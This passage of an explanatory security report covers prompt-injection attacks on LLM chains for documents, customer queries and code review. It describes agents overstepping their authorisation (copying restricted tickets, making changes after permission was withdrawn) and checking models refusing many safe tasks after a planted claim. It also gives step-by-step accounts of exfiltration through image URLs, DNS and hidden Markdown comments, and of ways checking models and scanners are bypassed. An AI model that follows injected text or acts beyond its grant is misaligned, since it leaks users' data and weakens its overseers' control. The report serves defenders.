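The packaging contract could produce the same false saving even without a hostile passage. If the summary stage mistakes a quarterly price for an annual one, every later stage can work correctly and still produce the wrong recommendation. The figure may then appear in the report's text, a table and a chart, which seem to confirm one another although all three depend on the same summary. To find the mistake, someone would have to check the report against the contract, because the summary contains the same error.

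Experiments by Hu and Santos suggest such errors are a practical concern. Ordinary summarising sometimes turned an unconfirmed claim into a stated fact, and a single false record lowered accuracy. Neither Hu nor Santos measured how often this happens in companies' own reports.

Private material can also enter a summary by accident. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reported that in early 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails that users had labelled confidential, even where companies had set rules to prevent data loss. In notice CW1226324, Microsoft blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, which quotes the notice, adds that the inbox folder was unaffected,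 though sent messages can include earlier emails in a thread.

Customers discovered the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft began fixing it gradually on 10 February, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* warned that the fault may have affected confidential emails from before 20 February, and reported that Microsoft considered it a "non-issue". TechInformed found that the public copies of Microsoft's incident notices did not disclose when the fault began, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

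The reports describe Copilot reading emails in users' own folders, not sending them to strangers. But in a chain, unless the software copies an email's confidentiality label to the summary, the analysis and report stages receive the material with no sign that it is restricted. They could then include it in a report for people who have no permission to read the original.

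## Where can a customer-query chain be attacked?

A customer-query chain reads messages from strangers, so an attacker does not need to be a supplier or know an employee's email address. Its replies can also carry private data back to the person who asked. A message passes through up to six points: the form or chat window, the intent classifier, the retrieval of customer records, the answering model, any action such as a refund, and the stored ticket or log.

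### The form and the chat window

An attacker can quickly learn from a chat assistant's replies which subjects it will discuss, which tools it has and what it refuses. The internet security company Akamai argues that the strongest prompt attacks begin with this kind of reconnaissance. In a well-designed chat, however, the chain has only the access rights of the customer who is typing, which limits what the attacker can reach.

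A web form gives the attacker no such feedback, but the company stores the text, and an employee's agent may read it days later. That agent often has access to many customers' records. In the most serious cases described below, the attack came through a web form in this way.

The intake software also identifies who is writing. In early 2026 AppOmni, a company that looks for security faults in cloud software, disclosed a flaw called BodySnatcher in ServiceNow, a platform on which companies run their support desks. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, an attacker who knew an account holder's email address could impersonate that person. destinationCRM's *AI in CRM* reports that the attacker also needed a shared key that never changed. With a supervisor's identity, an intruder could tell the AI to create accounts or export customer files. The error came from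 the software around the model, which supplied the wrong identity. ServiceNow fixed the flaw quickly. An attacker who steals a chatbot's access token can bypass the form and the chat window.

### What a wrong label gives an attacker

If only one route has the refund tool, the intent classifier's label controls access to that tool as well as sorting messages. Salesforce presents the label this way in its training material for Agentforce, its platform for building AI agents. The material describes an agent's type, its topics with their instructions, and its permitted actions as overlapping guardrails.

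For example, if a message about a late parcel is labelled "refund", it goes to a model that can pay out money. The attacker may have no right to a refund, but now has to mislead only the answering model to get one. If the label had been correct, the answering model would have had no refund tool.

A wrong label can also send a message to the wrong department. If a customer reports that someone has taken over their account and the classifier labels the report "delivery", it goes to a queue where nobody can freeze the account. This gives the thief more time, even if they never use the refund tool.

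Some routes have weaker protection than others. A company might use a cheap model with few checks for routine questions and a more carefully tested one for payments. An attacker would then prefer the route for routine questions, especially if its model can still look up customer records. Price and size are poor guides to which route is weaker. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) tested 31 models and found that better reasoning improved security, but size did not correlate with it.

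Classifiers also make mistakes without an attacker. If one labels 98% of 10,000 daily messages correctly, it misroutes 200 a day. Ordinary customers will rarely notice or exploit this, but an attacker can reword a message and try again until the label changes. A message can also contain two requests and receive only one label, and a classifier that reads only the opening message will miss a later change of subject.

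For these reasons, a label is a weak basis for allowing the chain to spend money. The order record is a stronger basis because it shows whether the customer bought the item, returned it and has already received a refund, and the customer cannot change it by rewording a message.

### A retailer's shopping assistant

An attacker may be able to bypass the classifier through another input instead of misleading it. In July 2026, the security vendor Rein Security reported such a gap in a major retailer's shopping assistant. The assistant compared products and answered questions, and appeared to use an intent classifier to keep conversations on shopping. The app filtered its chat window more strictly than its ordinary search field, and text typed into the search field could bypass the classifier.

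SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes five linked steps. The division in the last column is an inference from that description.

| Step | What Rein Security reported | Main kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product comparison feature retrieved a web page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant treated its text as instructions | Model |
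| 2 | Text in the search field bypassed the intent classifier | Ordinary software |
| 3 | The assistant disclosed part of its internal instructions and information about its tools | Model |
| 4 | Text sent to the assistant caused code to run in its backend | Ordinary software, reached through the model |
| 5 | Keys for Google Maps were readable in the app's decrypted traffic | Ordinary software |

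The division is not exact. In the first step, developers had also chosen to let the assistant fetch outside pages. In the fourth, the model may have produced a harmful command, but only the surrounding software could run it. The fifth step appears not to have needed a model, since anyone who could decrypt the app's traffic on their own device could find the keys.

Developers can fix the software faults by applying the same filter to every input, stopping a model's output from running as code and restricting what a key can do. The first and third steps of the attack are harder to rule out, because there is no reliable way to make a model ignore instructions in the text it reads.

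Rein Security used the case to argue that filters on a model's input and output are not enough, and that companies should monitor what an agent does after it accepts a request. As a vendor, Rein Security has a commercial interest in such findings, and outsiders cannot check this one because the company withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons. The researchers worked through the public mobile app and said they had changed no production system and seen no other user's data, so their report does not show how far an attacker could have gone after running code. They told the retailer about the faults on 13 March 2026 and said it had not fixed them by 16 July.

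### Customer records and ForcedLeak

To answer a question about an order, the chain has to retrieve the customer's records. If ordinary code takes the account number from the customer's login, the model cannot select someone else's account. If the model supplies the number, a customer may be able to write a message that makes it retrieve another person's record. The records can also contain hostile text that an outsider entered earlier.

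ForcedLeak, a fault in Salesforce's Agentforce, let attackers use stored hostile text to exploit an agent's broad access to records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets website visitors and conference attendees enter their details in a form. It saves the details in the company's customer database as a "lead", meaning a possible buyer, and employees can ask an Agentforce agent about them. The start-up Noma Security found that text entered in this form could make the agent send private customer data to an outsider.

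Noma first asked an Agentforce agent a general-knowledge question unrelated to Salesforce data. The agent answered it, which suggested that its topic limits were loose (Martin, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, 2025). The researchers then put hostile instructions in the description field of the Web-to-Lead form, which accepted long entries. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent a routine question about the lead. The agent then followed them along with the employee's request. It queried the database for sensitive lead data and put the results in the web address of an image. The request for that image sent the data to Noma's server.

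Salesforce's pages could load content only from approved domains, a rule that should have blocked the request. But one approved domain had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma said that the theft "would have been impossible" without a way round this rule. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, which had discovered EchoLeak, called ForcedLeak a variant of that attack. Both attacks sent data out through an address that the software trusted, but EchoLeak used a working Microsoft service and ForcedLeak used the expired domain.

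Noma reported the fault on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. Its severity score rose from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Companies were at risk if they used Agentforce with the Web-to-Lead form switched on.

Salesforce regained control of the expired domain. From 8 September it also required an administrator to approve any outside address that an agent generates or calls. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that companies had to list every outside site their agents used, such as a feedback form, or the agents' links to those sites would stop working. The Salesforce web app now removes unapproved addresses from an agent's answer before the browser displays it, so an image request cannot send data to those addresses. Salesforce's *Add Trusted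 URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes the same default for that product.

This change blocks one way for data to leak but does not stop an agent from following instructions in a stranger's text. Salesforce described it as protection "after a successful prompt injection". Noma also advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious entries, because hostile text submitted before the fix could still be in the database.

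### Two more ways out

Within a year of ForcedLeak's publication, researchers had found two more ways to extract data from Agentforce by entering text in a public form. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that Capsule Security had used public forms to extract company data from both Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. In the first Agentforce attack, which Capsule named PipeLeak, the agent retrieved customer data and emailed it to the attacker. Capsule found no limit on how much data the agent would send.

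A rule about web addresses would not stop an email from carrying data in its text. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario and that agents now need a person's confirmation by default before they take email actions.

The second way out used the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up the numerical address of a website. A lookup can leak data if the name being looked up contains that data. In September 2026 Zenity Labs described how an agent that processed a hostile form could leak company names and deal sizes in this way, despite Salesforce's rule on approved addresses. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attacker needed no Salesforce account and the employee did not have to click on anything. Zenity, which called the fault SalesBleed, had told Salesforce about it in June,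 and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

The published accounts of all three faults describe researchers' demonstrations and name no customer that lost data, but they are strong evidence that blocking the routes by which data leaves, one at a time, does not fix the underlying problem. Zenity warned that any other agent that meets three conditions has the same weakness, and those conditions closely match the ones Willison identified for data theft. Many customer service agents have to read both strangers' text and private records.

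### When the answer itself is wrong

The answering model can cost a company money even without an attacker or a refund tool. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's site stating that Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

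In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

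The decision concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence of how often language models make such mistakes. The case is relevant to liability because a company may have to honour a wrong answer even when the correct policy is one click away and its payment system has refused the claim.

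The tribunal also required Moffatt to have relied reasonably on the answer. A customer who had manipulated a chatbot into promising a discount would probably find reasonable reliance much harder to show than an honest customer would.

### Refunds, emails and other actions

When the answer stage requests a refund, ordinary code carries it out. That code may enforce a limit, but a limit on each refund does not cap the total. If a shop allows automatic refunds of up to £50 and does not count them, a customer could obtain forty and receive £2,000 without exceeding the limit.

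If the code issues a payment before a checking model reviews the draft reply, a rejection can stop the reply but not the payment. A checking model that receives only the draft may have no indication that a payment was made.

Developers often also write limits on the model's actions into its instructions. Salesforce advises customers to write guardrails in ordinary language, and describes supervising models that check prompts and responses for problems. But a written guardrail reaches the model in the same sequence of text as the customer's message, so the model may fail to follow it. The security vendor PromptArmor writes in *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* that removing unapproved web addresses protects the answer Agentforce displays, but that an agent's tools need other safeguards, such as approval by a person.

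### Tickets and the Now Assist finding

An attack can also start after the customer's conversation has ended. Many queries create a support ticket, which employees' AI agents later sort or summarise. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of cloud software research at AppOmni, published tests on Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI agents. The tests showed that text in a ticket could lead one agent to call another that had wider permissions.

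In the main test, one agent read and categorised tickets, and another could read, create and update records. Costello set up a user who could create tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, he created a ticket with hostile text in its description. An administrator then used the first agent on that ticket. The agent brought in the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

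The data reached the attacker without leaving ServiceNow, so a list of approved outside addresses would not have stopped it. In other tests, the agents gave administrator rights to a malicious user and, where the system could send email, sent out the contents of records.

The attack worked because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who starts the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. The agents therefore used the administrator's rights to serve the person who wrote the ticket, which made them confused deputies. Three default settings allowed the agents to cooperate. The available models supported a feature that lets one agent find another, agents on the same channel automatically joined one team, and each newly published agent was open to requests from the others. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators do not know about the components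 that pass work between agents.

When Costello reported this, ServiceNow replied that the system was operating as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default, AdExchanger reported in early 2026. This account of ServiceNow's reply comes from Costello, who also told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings.

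The two sides therefore agree on what the software does but differ on who should prevent the harm. In ServiceNow's favour, the agents used only permissions that the administrator already had, and a company could have configured the agents differently. But the administrator had asked for help with one ticket and had not chosen to copy a restricted one. Because ServiceNow treats this as a configuration issue, customers cannot wait for a patch and have to find the relevant settings themselves.

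AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors such agents, recommends that a person approve every action that changes records or sends email. It also advises companies to put agents with different tasks in separate teams, so that a ticket-sorting agent cannot call on one that edits records. Costello told AdExchanger that only human approval would fix the problem, but acknowledged that it would undercut the automation that companies want. He also thinks ServiceNow should turn communication between agents off by default.

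## Can a checking model be relied on to stop an attack?

A company may use a checking model to approve refunds and emails instead of having an employee approve each one. The model can catch rude, mistaken or irrelevant replies, but it is much less dependable against an attacker, because a reply can pass all those checks while the chain carries out an unauthorised action.

### Quality and authorisation

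A checking model usually judges quality. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes such models scoring responses, assessing whether data is relevant and correct, and checking whether agents behave as intended. In a customer-query chain, the model typically checks whether the draft is polite, correct and on topic. For security, though, the question is whether someone with the right to approve the action approved it for this customer and this amount.

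Suppose a customer writes that a manager agreed by phone to refund £180 for a damaged lamp. The answering model requests the refund and drafts an apology confirming it. The draft is courteous and the price matches the order, so a checking model instructed to check tone and price will pass it, although nothing shows that a manager agreed. Adding "make sure the refund was authorised" to the instructions does not help unless the checking model also has a record of the authorisation that the customer could not have written.

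A test that doesn't use a model can have the same blind spot. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) used three tasks from a public customer-service benchmark: an address change, a return and a cancellation. He added a rule that the agent could act only while it had permission for the account, then withdrew the permission just before the change. Four of the five models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, made the change in all twelve of their runs. The benchmark's scorer gave full marks each time because it only compares the final database with the expected one. When notified of the withdrawal, these four models did not make the change.

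Models can also judge wrongly when asked directly whether an action is authorised. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the software told each model when a fact or approval behind an action was no longer valid, and the model had to commit or abort the action. Qwen2.5-7B committed 207 of 215 invalid actions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 committed none, but it also aborted 32 of 54 valid ones. GPT-5.6 Sol committed four invalid actions and aborted every valid one, citing a further check that the test did not allow.

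Checking models do better when they have a full record of what happened. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), judge models that reviewed agents' work afterwards agreed with a person every time about whether a task was complete and 97% of the time about authorisation. However, they could still treat background information as permission where a person would read the permission more narrowly.

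### What the checking model reads

A checking model needs the customer's message to judge whether a reply answers it, and that message may contain the attack. Withholding the message only partly solves this, because the reply may repeat the hostile text. The checking model may also share the weaknesses of the model it checks.

Attackers can deceive checking models too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a malicious input to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

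### What happens when the checker fails

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, published in September 2026, tested whether a chain can stay safe after its checking stage has failed. The researchers built a chain of four agents around a database of 1,000 email records. The Supervisor, which was ordinary code, called the others in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieved and summarised a document, the Validator approved or refused the requested action, and the Executor carried out approved actions. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds (numbers that set a program's random choices), giving 180 trials per set-up.

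The researchers used two main measures. The unsafe action rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out. The judgment bypass rate is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack skipped or overrode the Validator's real review. Using both, they could tell a chain whose Validator resisted the attack from one whose Validator failed but did no damage.

In the first attack, a scripted routine took the Validator's place and forged an approval for every task. In the second, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed the task already had approval. The Executor applied the two protections in the table, a signed approval and a policy check, before acting.

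| Attack | Protections | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval, with an added filter | On | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

In the first attack, the protections reduced unsafe actions from 100% to 0%, even though the Validator remained compromised. The 100% bypass rate was built into the test, because the scripted routine never called a model. The result therefore shows that a policy check can prevent unsafe actions when a checker has failed, but it does not show how easily a checker fails.

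The finding that no unsafe actions got through also depends on the policy. In the main runs, the policy check used the same labels that the researchers used to grade the results, so it was bound to refuse the unsafe tasks. The researchers repeated the attack with a separate, hand-written list of permitted actions and data, and again no unsafe action got through. But the same team wrote the tasks and both policies. A company that forgets to restrict a dangerous action would not be protected against it.

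### A forged approval that stopped legitimate work

The forged approval in the document got no unsafe action through, even with the protections off. The Validator treated the claim as suspicious and also refused many safe tasks, including 53 of 108 trials with the protections on. The protections did not cause these refusals, because they act only after the Validator approves something. An attacker who cannot steal anything from such a chain could still use a planted document to halt about half of its work.

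The researchers then added a filter between the Researcher and the Validator. The filter was another call to the same model, instructed to remove any claim that someone had already reviewed or approved the task. It removed the forged claim in 97.2% of attacked trials, and refusals of safe tasks fell from 49.1% to 7.4% (eight of 108). In a separate test on 60 clean documents, it removed nothing. The paper reports no refusal rate for clean documents, but the size of the fall suggests that the forged claim had caused most of the refusals.

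The filter made the chain more useful but had a small drawback. Once it had removed the suspicious claim, the Validator judged the tasks on their content and approved three of 72 unsafe ones. The policy check stopped all three. Without that check, some harmful actions that the Validator had previously refused would have gone through.

All three model-based steps used Gemma 4 31B, so other models may behave differently. The forged claim was also conspicuous, and the researchers warn against expecting the same results from an attacker who adapts. In Hu's experiments, described earlier, several models approved most requests that came with a brief, plain statement of authorisation, so a modest claim may be more likely to succeed than an elaborate one.

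### Why a signature does not prove permission

In the experiment, software signed the approval by combining its details with a secret key to calculate a short code. The Executor repeated the calculation to check whether the codes matched. A match proves that the approval came from someone with the key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the key holder had the right to approve the action.

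To find out which protection had stopped the first attack, the researchers tested each one alone against an attacker who had the secret key, with one seed and 60 trials per condition. The signature alone gave the same results as no protection, while the policy check alone gave the same results as both protections together. Against an attacker without the key, a signature can still prevent forgery, tie an approval to one task and prevent its reuse, but the experiment did not test these benefits.

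An attacker may not need the signing key. If a hostile message gets a checking model to approve a £2,000 refund, the software around the model will sign that approval with the real key. The signature correctly shows that the approval came from the checking stage, but only the company's refund rules and the order record can show whether the refund is allowed.

The action that follows a real approval can also differ from the one approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories with fixes from three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments the approval screen had not shown. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

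### When nearly every alarm is false

Even an accurate checking model can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives a million queries, of which 100 are hostile, and its checking model catches 97% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries. The model would flag 97 attacks and 9,999 harmless queries, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
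|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an employee spends two minutes on each, the company pays for more than 330 hours of work to find 97 attacks, and three still get through. If the chain blocks flagged queries automatically, 9,999 harmless customer queries go unanswered. For half the alarms to be real, the checking model would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless query in 10,000.

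These error rates are realistic. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested small models trained to detect prompt injection. With the false-alarm rate set at 1% on ordinary text, two of them caught 98.4% and 96.3% of attacks. At the settings chosen for normal use, if one input in ten were hostile, 89% of the better model's alarms would be correct, and 81% of the other's. If one input in a thousand were hostile, those figures would fall to 7% and 4%.

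Some harmless messages cause far more false alarms than others. The better detector flagged 31.4% of harmless prompts about security-related subjects from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts as a stress test, so the figure does not predict the false-alarm rate in normal use. It suggests, however, that a customer who reports a phishing email could be more likely to trigger an alarm than one who asks about a parcel. Extra training on harmless lookalikes reduced false alarms on specially written prompts from 48.1% to 0.1%, but barely changed the rate on the public prompts, which ended at 31.0%.

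A chain may also check many pieces of text in one job. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) argues that a detector which screens everything an agent's tools return will see far more harmless text than hostile text, so its performance at very low false-alarm rates matters most. If a document chain screens 20 passages for each report, and each passage has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless reports will trigger at least one false alarm.

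When attacks are more common, a larger share of the alarms are true. If 10,000 of the million queries were hostile, perhaps during an organised campaign, the same checking model would raise 9,700 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. A false alarm also does more harm if it freezes a customer's account than if it only makes the answering model try again.

### The case for checking models

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025) report one of the most favourable results in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. They tested one design in which a guard model checked the answer before release, and another in which a coordinator model screened the query before the main model received it. The attacks succeeded 20% to 30% of the time without these defences and never succeeded with them.

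The total of 55 attacks and 400 runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only 200 runs had a defence switched on, and 100 of those tested a simple rule-based filter, which also stopped every attack. The two multi-model designs had 50 runs each. Even if those 100 runs were independent, zero successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of about 3%, and the runs repeated a smaller set of attacks. The main models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, were already old. Hossain and colleagues claim that legitimate queries still worked but give no figures, and they leave testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

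Better evidence comes from a product in daily use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checking model for the company's coding assistant. Before a riskier action runs, this model checks whether the user authorised it, but does not judge whether it is good work. The model receives only the user's messages and the actions the assistant requests. The software removes the assistant's explanations, which could lead the checking model to a bad decision, and the text that tools return, where hostile instructions are most likely to enter.

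The check has two steps. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, and a slower review of the flagged actions reduced that rate to 0.4%. But the review also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone beyond its instructions. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

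In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but mistook a related instruction for permission to take the action. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise the assistant to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, despite these misses, the checking model caught more dangerous actions than developers who approved requests by hand, though this comes from the company's internal evaluation. Users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic says that many stopped paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the check would be on by default for several plans, while enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Anthropic does not recommend the check as a replacement for careful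 human review of important systems.

Google takes a similar approach in its Chrome browser, where a separate model can veto an agent's action if it does not serve the user's goal (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). This model receives only a description of the proposed action, so text on a hostile web page cannot reach it directly. Chrome also uses fixed rules, such as requiring the user's confirmation before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites. Parker gives no figures for how well the checking model works.

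This design needs special care when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the work at the hand-off, while the original request is still available for comparison, and again when the result comes back, in case the second agent has read something hostile.

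Anthropic's and Google's designs both use the user's request to decide what is allowed. That suits a document chain in which an employee asks for a report, because an email to an unknown address would not match the request. It suits a customer-query chain much less well, because the customer may be the attacker, and a £180 refund would match the customer's request whether or not the company owes the money.

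In that setting, the authority for an action has to come from outside the conversation. *AGATE* (2026), a proposed defence for agents, accepts authority only from the operator's declarations and explicit grants, never from text, and decides without a language model. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a security standards group, advises companies to enforce permissions in the systems that carry out actions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes keeping the checking model as an adviser, behind fixed checks that no text can override, and applies the same rule to any further model added to supervise it.

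## What can outsiders' text do to a model that reviews code?

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Many companies use GitHub or GitLab, where almost anyone with an account can post text to a public repository. Outsiders can open an issue to report a fault or ask for a feature. They can also copy the repository (a fork), change the copy and propose the change as a pull request. A model that reviews code may read the titles, descriptions and comments of both issues and pull requests.

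### How a review starts and what it can reach

On GitHub, a workflow file in the repository lists automated jobs and the events that start them, such as a new pull request or comment. GitHub runs each job on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft, the runner may receive the code along with secrets such as a GitHub token, cloud passwords and keys for publishing packages.

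In an AI review job, software puts a pull request's title, description, comments and changed code into a model's input, then posts the output as a comment or runs any tool calls it contains. The job needs an API key, which gives it access to the model at the project's expense. It usually also needs a GitHub token to post comments. Both secrets are then on the same machine as text written by an outsider.

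In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's ready-made Claude Code job, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 to Google's Gemini. Not all of these jobs are open to attack by outsiders. By default, GitHub withholds a repository's secrets from pull requests that come from forks, but a project that wants automatic reviews of outside contributions can choose a trigger that supplies the secrets.

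### Cloudflare's reviewers

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that reviews the company's internal code on GitLab. Ordinary code first removes files that rarely need review, such as automatically generated code and lists of package versions, and then decides how many models to use. A change of up to ten lines gets one general reviewer and a coordinator, and a change of up to 100 lines gets four agents. Larger changes, and any that touch security-related files, get up to seven specialised reviewers and the coordinator.

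Each specialist looks for one kind of problem, such as a security flaw or slow code, and can search the rest of the repository. It labels each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. The coordinator, which runs on a more capable model for all but the smallest changes, removes duplicates and apparent false positives, then approves or blocks the request. A single warning does not prevent approval, but a critical finding blocks the merge. A human reviewer can override the block by posting a set phrase.

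Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. Engineers used the override 288 times, on 0.6% of the merge requests. These figures don't measure how many faults the system misses. Cloudflare does not consider it a replacement for human review, because the models struggle with the reasons behind a design, effects on other systems and faults that depend on timing.

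The coordinator's input uses tags to separate the description, comments and other parts. Cloudflare deletes any such tags that an engineer types into a request, so that a description cannot be mistaken for another part of the input. However, an ordinary sentence in the description can still act as an instruction. Another gap is that the initial filter skips most files marked as generated, so whoever writes a file can influence whether the models receive it. These gaps matter less at Cloudflare than they would in a public project, because the requests come from its own engineers.

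### Four kinds of agent

A review agent is one of several kinds that work on repositories. The table describes their usual roles.

| Agent | Usually starts when | Reads | May do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Someone opens an issue | The issue's title, text and comments | Label, edit or answer issues |
| Review | Someone opens or updates a pull request | The changed code, the description, comments and project instructions | Comment, and sometimes approve or block |
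| Build | An automated test or build fails | Error logs and the code that failed | Change the code and submit a fix |
| Coding | Someone assigns it an issue or mentions it | The issue and the repository | Write code, run commands and open a pull request |

An agent's role does not reliably indicate its permissions. Isbarov and colleagues tested example agents published by vendors. Anthropic's triage agent had unrestricted tools and accepted issues from anyone, although triage sounds less sensitive than code review. Anthropic's review agent could use only a few commands for reading and commenting on a pull request.

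### What a maintainer sees and what the model receives

People write issues and comments in Markdown, a simple notation that GitHub turns into a formatted page. Markdown can include HTML comments, which a browser does not display. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, normally reads the formatted page, while the model usually receives the raw text, including the hidden HTML comments. The maintainer could open the raw text, but has little reason to when an issue looks harmless.

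Microsoft found instructions hidden in this way in an issue on a public repository. In another case, the hostile text was visible but looked like a feature request. The agent that handled it could search and read files and open pull requests. It followed the issue's instructions and added invisible code to a documentation page. If someone had merged the change, the page would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The repository was a fork of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which attacks worked.

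### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, Daelman showed in *PromptPwnd* that an outsider could extract secrets from a triage job in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding assistant, by filing an issue. Daelman works for Aikido Security, which sells software that looks for such flaws.

The job copied the issue's title and description into the model's input, so anyone who could open an issue could supply the text. The job also held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests. Daelman tested the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. Hostile text in an issue made the model copy the Gemini key and the GitHub token into that issue, where anyone could have read them on the real repository.

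Google's developers had protected the job against an older kind of attack, in which text from an issue runs directly as a command. That protection did not help here, because the model read the text and then called a permitted command itself.

Google fixed the job within four days. Daelman had reported the fault through Google's reward programme for open-source software, but does not mention a payment, a public advisory or a CVE number.

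Daelman found the same pattern in jobs that use other vendors' models. By default, Claude Code and Codex jobs run only when someone with permission to change the repository triggers them. If a project removes this restriction, Daelman writes, it is "almost always possible" to leak a privileged GitHub token from a Claude Code job. A Codex job is vulnerable only if the project also changes a second safety setting.

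Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected but does not name them. CyberScoop reported that Aikido was withholding some evidence while it worked with other companies. The Gemini case is well documented, but outsiders cannot check how many companies were affected.

### Comment and Control

Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, reported similar leaks from three vendors' agents in April 2026. Guan found the first alone and the other two with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. In each case the hostile text arrived and the secrets left through GitHub, so the attacker needed no other server.

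| Agent | Where the text entered | What leaked | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, in a comment and the job's log | Rated the fault critical, blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | The title and comments of an issue | A Gemini API key, in a public comment | Added protective instructions to the model's input | $1,337 |
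| Copilot Agent (GitHub, owned by Microsoft) | A hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, in a file within a pull request | Closed the report, later reopened it and called the fault a known limitation | $500 |

An outsider could start the Claude and Gemini jobs directly if the project let outside contributions trigger them and gave the jobs access to secrets. For Copilot, someone in the project had to assign the issue to the agent. That person saw only an innocent request on the formatted page, so assigning the issue did not mean they had approved what the model received.

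The Copilot attack also got past three protections in the surrounding software. GitHub had removed secrets from the commands the model ran, but not from the main program on the same machine. A scanner checked outgoing changes for recognisable tokens, but missed them because the agent had encoded them. A firewall limited outside connections, but it had to allow GitHub, where the agent sent the file.

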